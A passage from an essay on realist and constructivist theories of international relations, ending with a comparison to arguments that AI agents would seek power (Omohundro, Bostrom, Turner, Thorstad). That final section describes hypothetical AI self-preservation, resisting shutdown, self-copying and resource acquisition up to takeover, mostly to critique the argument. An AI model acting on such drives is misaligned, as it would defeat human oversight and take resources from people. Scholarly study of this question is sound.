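Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) asked the narrower question of whether a conqueror can extract much from a modern industrial country. Many scholars thought nationalism had made occupation too expensive. Liberman studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945 and Soviet control of Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989.

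He concluded that conquest can pay if the occupier is ruthless. Modern societies produce more than their people need to live on, so an occupier has more to take. They also depend on railways, factories and ration offices, which a small number of troops can control, and most people will go to work if the alternative is hunger or prison. From 1940 Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for occupation expenses, far more than the occupation cost. In the Ruhr, strikes kept coal from the French for months in 1923, but the French collected more once the resistance collapsed.

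These findings weaken one defensive realist argument, that conquered land is usually a burden, but they do not show that the conqueror ends up safer. In the example above, Norland gained all 20 units from the province and was still worse off, because Sund had joined Merrow. Germany exploited France very efficiently but still lost the war. Liberman's results therefore matter most where other states fail to balance against the conqueror. His cases also come from a handful of empires, most of them brutal, so a government unwilling to starve or shoot people should expect to gain less.

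### How often do states die?

Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007), the first systematic study of why some states survive and others do not. Few should have disappeared if defenders usually win and threatened states usually find allies. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, a definition she repeats in Defense One's *Arming Ukraine and ‘The Return of Conquest?’* (2022). Some deaths are peaceful, as when Czechoslovakia divided into two countries after the Cold War, but most deaths before 1945 were violent.

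Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, a statistical method that follows each state through time and estimates what raises or lowers its risk of dying. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. She also found that violent state death almost ceased after 1945, and that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival.

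She explains the danger to buffer states as a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose Sund lies between Norland and Merrow, which would both be content to leave it alone. Each fears that the other will seize Sund to gain a better position to attack. Neither can convincingly promise not to, so each has a reason to take Sund first. Poland's neighbours divided it up in a similar way in the eighteenth century.

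Fazal's findings are a problem for both schools of realism. Mearsheimer says that states seek power because it is the best way to survive, but Fazal found that power made little difference to survival. Defensive realists expect threatened states to find protectors, but before 1945 many did not, and being important to two rivals put a state in more danger. However, great powers are few and seldom die, so the statistics mainly describe small and medium-sized states, whose fate depends on stronger neighbours. Fazal's results may therefore be weak evidence about whether a great power is safer as a hegemon.

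Fazal attributes the decline in violent deaths of states after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. But around the same time, nuclear weapons appeared, two superpowers guaranteed their allies' borders, and trade gave governments another way to get foreign resources. A comparison of the periods before and after 1945 therefore cannot easily separate all these effects.

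The result also depends on what counts as a state. Douglas Lemke, in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), studied the developing world and included territorial contenders, his term for groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. After 1945 these groups became less likely to die, but he found no such decline for recognized states in the developing world. A norm among recognized states does not easily explain this pattern. It suggests that much of the fall in state deaths occurred in Europe and other rich regions, where alliances and nuclear weapons also provided protection.

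Fazal did not think the change was permanent. In the Defense One interview, two months into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, she worried that the norm would weaken if the response to Russia faded, and noted that many governments outside the West had not imposed sanctions.

### When nobody stops the strongest

Defensive realists usually draw their evidence of balancing from Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) presented eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of international politics, including the ancient Near East, Greece, India, China and Rome. They concluded that the evidence does not support any theory that systems of states tend toward balance. In several cases one state came to dominate all the others.

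Assyria is one example. In 853 BCE the kings of Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller places joined forces against the Assyrian king at Qarqar, in modern Syria, and seem to have checked his advance. About 120 years later Damascus and Israel were attacking their neighbour Judah, whose king paid Assyria for help. The Assyrians conquered Damascus and then Israel, and Judah had to pay tribute.

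In ancient China, several large states fought one another for more than two centuries, and by 221 BCE one of them, Qin, had conquered the rest. Victoria Hui studies the case in *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007). Qin conscripted and taxed its people more effectively than its rivals did, and it bribed their ministers. The rivals formed alliances against Qin several times, but they also kept taking towns from one another, and the alliances fell apart.

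Wohlforth and colleagues suggest several reasons why balancing fails. Governments may not see in time which neighbour is the main threat. A weaker state may be unable to copy the reforms that made its rival strong, because they would threaten its own nobles or officials. And each state would like somebody else to do the fighting. Suppose Merrow has a 50 percent chance of holding out against Norland, or 60 percent if Sund joins in, but Sund would lose 10 by fighting. Stopping Norland is worth 80 to Sund and 100 to Merrow, so the higher chance is worth 8 to Sund and 10 to Merrow. The two states' combined gain of 18 would exceed the loss of 10, but Sund would bear the whole loss and gain only 8, so it stays out.

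They also found that success depended on whether a conqueror could govern what it had taken. It grows stronger with each conquest if it can tax and recruit in the new province, but not if it can only loot it. These ancient cases support Liberman's view that conquest only sometimes strengthens the conqueror.

Eight cases are enough to cast doubt on a strong law of balancing. At least four of these systems ended in domination, by Assyria, Qin, Rome and the Maurya empire in India. If systems of states avoided domination nine times out of ten, the chance of four or more failures in eight cases would be only about 1 in 200. That calculation assumes that the cases are independent and were not chosen because balancing had failed. Neither assumption is safe, since the Greek and Roman cases overlap, and historians know more about systems that left an empire behind. We therefore cannot use the eight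 cases to estimate how often balancing fails.

Scholars can also disagree about how to code a case. By 260 BCE China's states had resisted domination for two centuries, so a study that stops there would count the case as a success for balancing, while one that runs to 221 BCE would count it as a failure. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four volumes of this research and concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) that strong versions of balance-of-power theory could not survive it. He thought a weak version could, but only without the link between the pressures Waltz described and the outcomes Waltz predicted.

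The defensive realist case for restraint is weaker if balancing is unreliable, because a restrained state then cannot count on others to stop an unrestrained rival. Qin's neighbours might have been safer if one of them had been more ambitious early on. The ancient cases also make it harder to argue that bids for hegemony usually fail.

Qin's conquest supports offensive realism less than its proponents might expect. Mearsheimer assumes that great powers reason well and put survival first, but Qin's rivals kept quarrelling over towns as Qin absorbed them. Hegemony did not keep Qin safe either, since rebellions inside the empire destroyed it only about 15 years after it conquered its last rival.

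## Can shared ideas and identities change what anarchy leads states to do?

Offensive and defensive realists both assume that states under anarchy have to look after themselves and that they have their basic aims before they interact. Constructivists dispute both assumptions. Alexander Wendt argued in *Anarchy is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy alone is little help in predicting how states will behave. States with no government above them may become enemies or come to defend one another, depending on how they have treated each other.

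In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Wendt accepted all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions but denied that competition for power follows from them.

### Two strangers meet

Wendt imagines two actors meeting for the first time. Each wants to survive and can hurt the other, but neither has any urge to conquer. Suppose Norland and Merrow are in this position, and a Norland ship appears off Merrow's coast.

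Wendt thinks a realist would tell Merrow to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. He answers that mistakes can be fatal inside a country too, and that society would be impossible if people always planned for the worst. People instead act on what is likely, and Merrow cannot judge what is likely until the ship does something. In Wendt's own example, aliens visit Earth. We would treat them as enemies if they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, but if they came in one ship and seemed to say that they came in peace, we would stay alert and probably answer with something reassuring.

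Suppose the Norland ship covers its guns. Merrow has to guess what this means from what it can see and from what it would mean by doing the same. It sends out an unarmed boat, Norland interprets this and responds, and the exchange continues. After enough rounds, each side has settled expectations about the other and about what kind of neighbour it is itself. If Merrow had instead fired a warning shot and Norland had taken it for an attack, the same process could have led each country to expect the worst of the other, with good reason.

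Wendt concludes that self-help is an institution, by which he means a stable set of identities and interests that lasts only while people act on it. In the same way, there would be no professors or students if everyone forgot what a university was. In his view, states help create the threats they face by arming against one another.

The story is most convincing when the strangers can survive their mistakes. A state planning conquest can also cover its guns, since it can uncover them in a minute. If Norland and Merrow are about equally strong, Merrow can trust Norland, find out that it was wrong, and recover. If Norland is far stronger, Merrow may not survive its first mistake, so it has reason to be cautious even if the two have no history of hostility.

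### Aims that change along the way

In the arming game described earlier, Norland learned about Merrow, but its own goals never changed. Wendt thinks game theorists leave out changes in what states want. In their account, states that meet repeatedly may cooperate because they benefit from it. He thinks states that cooperate for long enough also begin to see themselves as partners, which changes what they count as a gain.

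He says a state may see another's gain in security as its own loss, be indifferent to it, or treat the other's security as part of its own. We can add these attitudes to the game by subtracting half of Merrow's payoff from Norland's, leaving Norland's unchanged, or adding half of Merrow's to it.

| Norland's attitude to Merrow | Both hold back | Only Norland arms | Only Merrow arms | Both arm | Norland holds back if the chance that Merrow arms is |
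|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | 1 | never low enough |
| Indifferent | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | one third or less |
| Friendly | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | two thirds or less |

The weapons and geography are the same in every row. A hostile Norland arms even if it is certain that Merrow will not. A friendly Norland does not arm at a 40 percent risk that Merrow will, although an indifferent Norland does.

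Wendt's argument challenges the realist claim that an observer can ignore states' final goals. If he is right, competition or its absence helps to produce those goals, which in turn affect how hard states compete.

Wendt grants that a state brings a governing apparatus and a desire to survive to its first meeting with another state. But he thinks states learn from one another what survival requires. Because they recognise each other as sovereign, they come to believe they must keep all their territory, although some would probably be safer with less. One of his examples was Israel without the West Bank. On this view, Mearsheimer's broad definition of survival, which includes keeping all of a state's territory, is partly a product of the states system.

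Under Wendt's argument, friendly states can still find power useful. Norway can treat Sweden's safety as its own and still want a good army because of Russia, but it loses a reason to want to be stronger than Sweden. The argument is therefore consistent with the claim that most states want some power, but not with the claim that each wants power relative to every other state.

### One aggressive neighbour

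The two strangers in Wendt's example are harmless, but real systems usually include at least one actor that is not. Wendt had already accepted much of what Schweller later argued about greedy states. He writes that one predator will get the better of a hundred pacifists because anarchy gives them no protection.

Wendt adds that the damage depends on when the predator appears. Countries that barely know one another each have to defend themselves, and they may learn to distrust everybody, whereas countries that already treat an attack on one as an attack on all will defend the victim together and can go on trusting each other. In 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, he thought NATO's members would not return to their old insecurities if they had reasons other than the Soviet threat to identify with one another. Most of them have not armed against each other since, although Greece and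 Turkey have, and the United States has remained by far the strongest member.

### Enemies, rivals and friends

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt described three cultures of anarchy, which he named after Hobbes, Locke and Kant. Each is based on the role states expect one another to play.

| Culture | Role | What a state expects of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | Enemy | They deny its right to exist and will use violence without limit. |
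| Lockean | Rival | They may use force to win a dispute, but will not try to destroy it. |
| Kantian | Friend | They will not use force against it and will help it against outside threats. |

Wendt now argued that only the Hobbesian culture is truly a self-help system, and he thought Waltz's theory implicitly assumes a Lockean culture. In 1992 he had asked what keeps the United States from conquering the Bahamas, or Australia from occupying Vanuatu, since neither would meet serious resistance. He argued that even their lack of interest in conquest depends on their recognising small states as sovereign. Western states gave no such recognition to the African and Native American peoples they conquered and enslaved.

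Culture in Wendt's sense can be hostile. Two countries that both "know" they are enemies share that knowledge, and it makes their behaviour as predictable as friendship would. Wendt also distinguishes three reasons for following a shared rule. A state may respect its neighbour's border because someone forces it to, because doing so is in its interest, or because it regards the border as legitimate. In ordinary times, an observer could not tell which reason applied.

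The more deeply states internalize a culture, the harder it is to change, whether it is one of enmity or friendship. When Alexander Wendt wrote that "anarchy is what states make of it," he did not mean that governments could end their rivalries by deciding to. He thought states could most easily leave a Hobbesian world if they competed only because they were forced to.

### Five hundred warheads and five

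In his best-known example, Wendt wrote in 1995 that 500 British nuclear warheads threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. A theory based only on capabilities would predict the opposite, since the British warheads could do far more damage.

A realist has at least two answers. First, Walt had already included perceived intentions among the things that make a state threatening. Second, Britain depends on the United States for the missiles that carry its warheads, which gives it a material reason to stay on good terms. Wendt replies to Walt that intentions are not a material fact, so a realist who relies on them is using Wendt's theory. And the United States would not have supplied the missiles to a country it feared. The British example is a problem for Mearsheimer in particular, because if states had to assume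 the worst about everyone's intentions, the United States would worry about Britain first.

However, the example does not show what made the two countries friends. They were enemies in 1812 and came close to war several times afterwards. Realists could say that the two countries drew together because they faced the same rivals in the twentieth century, and that the friendly feelings came later.

### Countries that do not expect to fight

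In 1957, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues used the term "security community" for a group of countries whose members have real assurance that they will settle their disputes without fighting. Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998), a collection of regional case studies. They looked for signs beyond peace itself, such as unfortified borders, military plans that no longer treat neighbours as enemies, and agreement about where threats come from, since two states may be at peace only because each deters the other.

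In the chapter on the United States and Canada, Sean Shore traced how trust grew between 1871 and 1940. Britain brought most of its garrisons home from Canada in 1871, and soldiers left the border before the two countries had much confidence in each other. People on both sides then grew used to an undefended border and became proud of it. Wendt's example of a first meeting would lead us to expect this order, with conduct changing before identity. Even so, in 1930 the American army and navy had a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada. Military planners are supposed to consider unlikely wars, so the plan is only weak evidence of mistrust, but it shows how hard it is to say when a security community begins.

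The most convincing cases, North America and Western Europe, are also places where one very strong state has kept or guaranteed the peace. Elsewhere the record is weaker. The book considered whether the Association of Southeast Asian Nations was becoming a security community, because its members had long avoided war with one another. Cambodia joined the year after the book came out, and in July 2025 it fought Thailand, a founding member, across their disputed border.

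### The norm against using nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain its restraint toward the Soviet Union after 1949. It explains less about the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, where the United States fought opponents without nuclear weapons, although the Soviet Union might have retaliated on behalf of those in Korea and Vietnam. Tannenwald used government records, memoirs and interviews to find out what officials said when the question of using nuclear weapons came up.

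She argues that no norm against using nuclear weapons restrained American leaders in 1945. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which suggests that it already constrained them. By the Gulf War of 1991, in her account, American leaders had absorbed the norm so fully that they hardly treated using nuclear weapons as an option.

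Some of the evidence from 1991 supports a more practical explanation. Colin Powell, the senior American general, had his staff work out how many nuclear weapons it would take to destroy an Iraqi armoured division in the desert. They found that it would take a considerable number, and Powell later wrote that this confirmed any doubts he had about the weapons' practicality.

Public opinion also seems less firm than a taboo would require. In a survey experiment published in 2013 by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Many respondents apparently follow the norm because they give up little by doing so. Presidents may feel more bound than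 survey respondents because they would have to give the order and answer for it.

### Attached to an enemy

Jennifer Mitzen's "Ontological Security in World Politics" (2006) explains why a rivalry might continue even when both sides could safely end it. Ontological security, a term she took from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, is an actor's stable sense of who it is, as distinct from its physical safety. Mitzen argues that states get this sense from their routine dealings with others and become attached to those routines, even dangerous ones. A government with a familiar enemy knows what its army is for and how to interpret events, and peace would take away that certainty before anything had replaced it.

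Wendt suggested in 1992 that the United States would resist threats to its identity as leader of anticommunist crusades more strongly than threats to its identity as a promoter of human rights. He also observed that after the Cold War, the Americans and the former Soviets both seemed unsure what their interests were.

If Mitzen is right, better information will not always end a security dilemma. In the earlier example, Norland became less afraid when Merrow scrapped its bridges. On Mitzen's account, Norland might instead look for a reason to disbelieve what its inspectors saw, because it has organised itself around the danger from Merrow. This helps explain why some security-seekers do not behave as Glaser and Kydd expect.

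Mitzen's article is mainly a theoretical argument, and the behaviour she describes is hard to tell apart from ordinary caution. Groups that profit from the rivalry may also cause this behaviour, as German landowners and admirals did in Jack Snyder's account. The clearest evidence for her argument would be a state that turned down reassurance when accepting it carried little risk and no powerful group stood to lose.

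### Mearsheimer's reply

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) grouped Wendt with several other writers as critical theorists and objected mainly that they could not explain why some ideas win and others lose. By his account, they conceded that states had behaved as realists expect from about 1300 until at least 1989, which is odd if people are free to think about anarchy differently. He added that when they do explain a change in ideas, they usually point to something material, such as an economic crisis or the destructiveness of nuclear weapons.

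Mearsheimer also thought there was already historical evidence against the claim. Some of these writers held that rulers in feudal Europe, between 800 and 1300, thought in terms of a shared Christian community and did not practise power politics. Mearsheimer cited a study by Markus Fischer, who found that feudal lords spoke of unity and lawfulness but still conquered their neighbours, formed alliances and settled disputes by force.

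Wendt replied in 1995 that he had never predicted peace, so war doesn't refute his theory, just as peace doesn't refute realism. This answers the charge of wishful thinking but does less to explain why some ideas prevail over others. His 1999 book goes further, naming four things that can move states from one culture to another: interdependence, a common fate, growing similarity and self-restraint. At least the first two depend partly on trade, weapons and geography, so Mearsheimer's point still has some force.

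The two also disagreed about Mikhail Gorbachev's role in ending the Cold War. Mearsheimer held that the Soviet Union gave up Eastern Europe because it could no longer afford its empire and could defend itself cheaply with nuclear weapons. Wendt agreed that the weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety. But he thought another leader might have responded to the same decline with aggression, and that Gorbachev deserves credit for seeing how Soviet conduct kept the Cold War going. Japan's leaders did choose war in 1941 when they saw their position getting worse, though they had no nuclear weapons.

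Mearsheimer also noted that by the end of 1992 Russia was treating its neighbours as a traditional great power would. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that observation look stronger than it did at the time, though a constructivist could reply that the West and Russia never built the relationship Gorbachev hoped for.

### Copeland's reply

Dale Copeland reviewed Wendt's book in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000) and made what is probably the strongest realist objection, that Wendt had neglected uncertainty. In the version in *Constructivism and International Relations*, Copeland says that states watch relative power so closely because they are unsure of each other's present intentions and, above all, future ones.

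Norland can learn a good deal about Merrow today from their shared culture. Suppose Norland is 98 percent sure that Merrow is friendly now, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance each year that a greedy government will take over permanently. The chance that Merrow will still be friendly in 20 years is 0.98 × 0.99^20, or about 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent chance of greed is the same as in the earlier game, where it made Norland arm once we made a modest allowance for fear. If a fleet takes 20 years to build, Norland has a reason to start now.

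Wendt's best response would be to question the 1 percent figure. If friendship has shaped what Merrow's voters, officials and generals want, a hostile government will find it harder to take power. At a tenth of a percent a year, the chance that Merrow is greedy in 20 years is only about 4 percent. At either rate, as with the bridges, Norland could safely wait if it could rearm in time.

Denmark and the United States had been allies since 1949 when Donald Trump, shortly before returning to office in January 2025, refused to rule out using military force to take control of Greenland, a Danish territory. That December, Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out force even against allies. Copeland's theory easily explains this. Wendt's can too, because he holds that a friendship exists only while both sides keep acting on it, but the Danes could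 not have used his theory in 2015 to judge how much to rely on the friendship.

### What evidence would separate the two sides?

Most peaceful relationships fit both the realist account and Wendt's, because common interests and friendly feelings tend to go together. We can best compare the accounts in cases where only one of these changes. If one of a group of friendly states becomes much stronger, realists expect the friends to begin hedging, while Wendt's account implies that a deep friendship should survive the shift.

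Germany may provide such a case. Since 2025 it has been rearming quickly, and it plans to spend far more on defence than France by the end of the decade. France and Poland, which it invaded in 1940 and 1939, have mostly welcomed this. But both fear Russia, and American troops are still in Germany, so realists would not expect them to object yet. If the Americans left, Russia became weak, and France and Poland still did not arm against Germany, realists would find that very hard to explain.

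Evidence from inside governments could also help. If a rule has shaped what officials want, the records should show that they seldom discuss breaking it and reject the idea as wrong when someone raises it. If they merely find the rule convenient, the records should show them weighing the consequences of breaking it. Tannenwald looked for such evidence and found some of both kinds for 1991. Officials may give moral reasons for a choice they made on practical grounds, or the reverse, so what they did when the consequences changed is better evidence than what they said.

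## How closely does the argument about power-seeking AI match the realist one?

Wendt's argument about anarchy begins with two strangers meeting, but the argument that AI agents would seek power requires only one actor, such as a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and gather resources unless their designers took steps to prevent it. He called these tendencies drives and expected them even in systems with harmless goals.

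He explained the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win chess games. If somebody unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take computing power that belongs to others, because both would help it win more. The aims of surviving and gaining resources follow from the robot's goal of winning and its ability to plan, even though nobody gave it those aims.

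*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turns this into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A very intelligent agent might care only about counting grains of sand, and we should not assume that greater intelligence would make it kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

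The orthogonality thesis plays a part similar to Mearsheimer's decision to ignore regime type. In both cases an observer is supposed to be able to predict a good deal without knowing what the actor ultimately wants.

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults, for example, have good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do so. When writers on AI say that an agent wants something, they mean that its plans are directed at achieving it. Realists use the word in much the same way when they write about what France wants.

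### The premises side by side

| Premise | Structural realists | Omohundro and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Great powers put it first. | It helps with any goal that lies in the future. |
| Resources | They matter because rivals have them too, so the share counts. | They serve almost any goal, so the amount counts. |
| Capability | States arm and innovate for fear of falling behind. | Better reasoning and technology help even without a rival. |
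| Protection of goals | A state guards its self-rule, but its aims may change with its government. | An agent guards its final goals, because a changed agent would work for something else. |
| Uncertainty | States cannot be sure of one another's intentions. | The argument does not need this premise. |
| Rationality | Mearsheimer assumes it. Waltz relies on competition to punish states that lack it. | Omohundro expects agents to make themselves rational. Bostrom assumes skill at planning. |

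The two accounts of survival differ more than they appear to. Mearsheimer and Rosato came to treat a state's survival as an end in itself. Bostrom treats survival only as a means to an agent's goals, and thinks that for software it may matter less than keeping those goals unchanged. If two identical copies of the chess robot are running, one loses little by shutting down while the other plays on. A government cannot copy its state, although East Germany's leaders gave up theirs when they thought another state would serve their people better.

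Realism has no close counterpart to the claim that an agent would protect its goals from change. Bostrom's agent would try to bind its future self, whereas Merrow's leaders could not bind their successors. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, and the most interesting ones involve other actors. In the talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with the idea that an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show its rival that it had done so. Its threat to retaliate would then be credible even if retaliation hurt the agent. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check that it had. If AI agents could do this, they would have a remedy that governments lack for the commitment problem.

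Both literatures draw on economics for their ideas about rationality, and Waltz took his comparison of states with firms from it. Omohundro describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will waste fuel driving in circles, and a clever opponent can get her to accept a series of bets she is certain to lose. Competition therefore pushes actors toward consistent preferences. But it corrects only the faults that rivals are already exploiting, whereas Omohundro expects an agent that can rewrite itself to look for faults nobody has found yet. Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent who does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs.

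### Usefulness and threat

The two arguments differ most when there are no other actors. If Norland were the only state on earth, nobody could invade it and relative power would mean nothing. It might still dig coal to heat its houses, but structural realists would see no pressure on it to seek power.

An AI agent in the same position would still gather resources. Suppose an agent on an empty planet wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It has one solar panel, which supplies enough power for a million digits a day. Building a second would take all of that power for 20 days. If the agent expects to work for 100 days, it would build the second panel, because 80 days at 2 million digits a day gives it 160 million digits instead of 100 million. If it expects to work for only 30 days, it would not, because building would cut its total from 30 million digits to 20 million. The second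 panel is worth building if the agent has more than 40 days.

Omohundro and Bostrom argue that AI agents would seek power because it is useful for most goals, while structural realists argue that states seek it because other states could threaten them. The two arguments also treat losses shared by everyone differently. If a drought halved every state's harvest, no state would be weaker compared with its rivals, so a realist government would have little new to fear. An AI agent that needed the grain for its goal would be worse off, because it would have half as much.

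Mearsheimer and Bostrom also differ over when an actor can stop seeking power. Mearsheimer thinks that only a hegemon can. Bostrom argues that even a "singleton", a superintelligent agent (one that reasons far better than any human) with no serious rival anywhere, would keep acquiring resources. Once it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could collect the resources of other star systems after a single launch. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the surplus to run more calculations on that planet's behalf or to build stronger defences around it. He notes, however, that a singleton would lose one reason for developing technology, the fear of falling behind in an arms race.

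Morgenthau's claim that power is always the immediate aim rests on power's usefulness, since his crusaders would have wanted power even if nobody had threatened them. But power for Morgenthau means control over people, so there would be none to seek on a planet without people. His other argument, about the lust for power, rests on neither usefulness nor threat because it makes power a final goal.

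Boyd's argument is even closer to Omohundro's. A castaway who wants to survive on his own terms has a reason to store food and build a boat even if he never meets anyone. In Boyd's paper, other people become rivals only when resources are scarce.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument from usefulness into mathematics. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and it may care about the state of some regions and not others. They reason that "resources can only lead to more freedom of action", so if the agent doesn't care about a region and can extract resources from it without a permanent loss, it does at least as well by extracting them. They call such an opportunity a cheap lunch, such as solar panels that generate at least as much energy as was spent on them. In their model, the agent has a reason not to disturb the region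 where humans live only if it cares what happens there, and even then the region may not be safe.

A strategist would object that resources can hurt their owner when others notice them, as happened when Norland seized a province and Sund joined Merrow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model only one decision-maker, so nobody responds to its gains. Bostrom concedes that his argument becomes more complicated for an agent that suspects it has powerful rivals, and that researchers do not yet understand how. The argument from usefulness is therefore strongest when the agent is alone, a case that structural realists ignore.

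### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the argument from usefulness. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains and criticises their result.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left one switches it off for good. The right one lets it choose whether to stay in the laboratory, move to a factory or move to a library. If each of these four outcomes has a value drawn at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best lies behind the right button three times in four. The agent presses the right button because the outcome it values most is probably there, and it need not care about having options.

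The theorem counts the ways to shuffle values among outcomes instead of drawing the values at random. Any four different values, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest value falls on being off in 6 of these and on one of the other three outcomes in 18. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for decisions with many steps. If the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, then at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second, however strongly the agent discounts the future.

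They also define power, as the agent's average ability to reach outcomes it values:

Power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R)

Here V is the total value of the agent's best course of action from its present position, R is the value of that position, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. The formula averages over the goals the agent might have. In the two-button case, if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays permanently in whatever outcome it reaches, the formula reduces to the average value of the best outcome available, which is 0.5 when the agent is off and 0.75 once it has pressed the right button.

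Keeping outcomes open is closer to Foch's freedom of action than to Morgenthau's control over people. Foch's commander kept a reserve because he did not know where the enemy would attack, and Turner's agent does better on average with three outcomes open because the average is taken over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others but, as Thorstad points out, they offer little argument for this.

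Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose the designers replace the off state with a place he calls Dreamland, where the agent moves among harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the other button still leads to three, the best outcome lies in Dreamland nine times in twelve. If the theorem is a good guide, we could make most agents harmless by building a Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, then counting four outcomes in the original case was no better justified.

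I think this is a serious problem for the theorem but a smaller one for Omohundro. A defender can say that a factory and a library differ in ways that matter to many goals, while two kinds of sleep hardly differ. That is plausible, but it depends on facts about the world and about which goals agents have, so the theorem alone no longer supports the conclusion.

Designers do not choose goals by shuffling either. If they train an agent to value being off most, it will press the left button, and what it would do with other values is irrelevant. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) draws on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they converge only on keeping options open, keeping their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. He adds that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would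 leave fewer agents to interact with.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any price

Thorstad's main objection is that people who argue from instrumental convergence to disaster run three claims together.

- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
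- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad agrees that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

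Realists have argued over the same question for decades. Waltz and Mearsheimer agree that states need and pursue power, but disagree about how much they pursue.

Defensive realists, though, mainly cite balancing by other states as the limit on power-seeking, whereas Thorstad cites the other things an agent cares about. Slenzok made a similar point about states when he compared security with health. Balancing fails if an AI becomes too strong for anyone to oppose, and Thorstad's limit fails if the agent has no other values that count for much.

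Bostrom deliberately leaves both limits out of his examples. His singleton has no rivals, and his agent that cares only about the digits of pi has no scruples. Even a modest goal might not stop such an agent from seeking more resources. He imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a mistake at 1 percent, and each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first check makes success 0.9 percentage points more likely, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each check uses up resources the agent values as much as a 0.05-point increase in the chance of success, it should stop after two, just as the island government stopped at two patrol boats. It would keep checking for ever only if checks used up nothing it valued. Bostrom states this condition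 and tries to meet it by arguing that self-copying spacecraft would let an agent gather resources while using up almost none.

People usually try to fill the gap Thorstad identifies by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from what people intended. He replies that slight misalignment is not enough. A system that cared a little too much about green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause disaster, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could state the objection, but it is weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do when nobody was asking. Thorstad's better point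 is that anyone who predicts extreme misalignment has to argue for it, since the usefulness of resources does not establish it.

### When would an AI attack?

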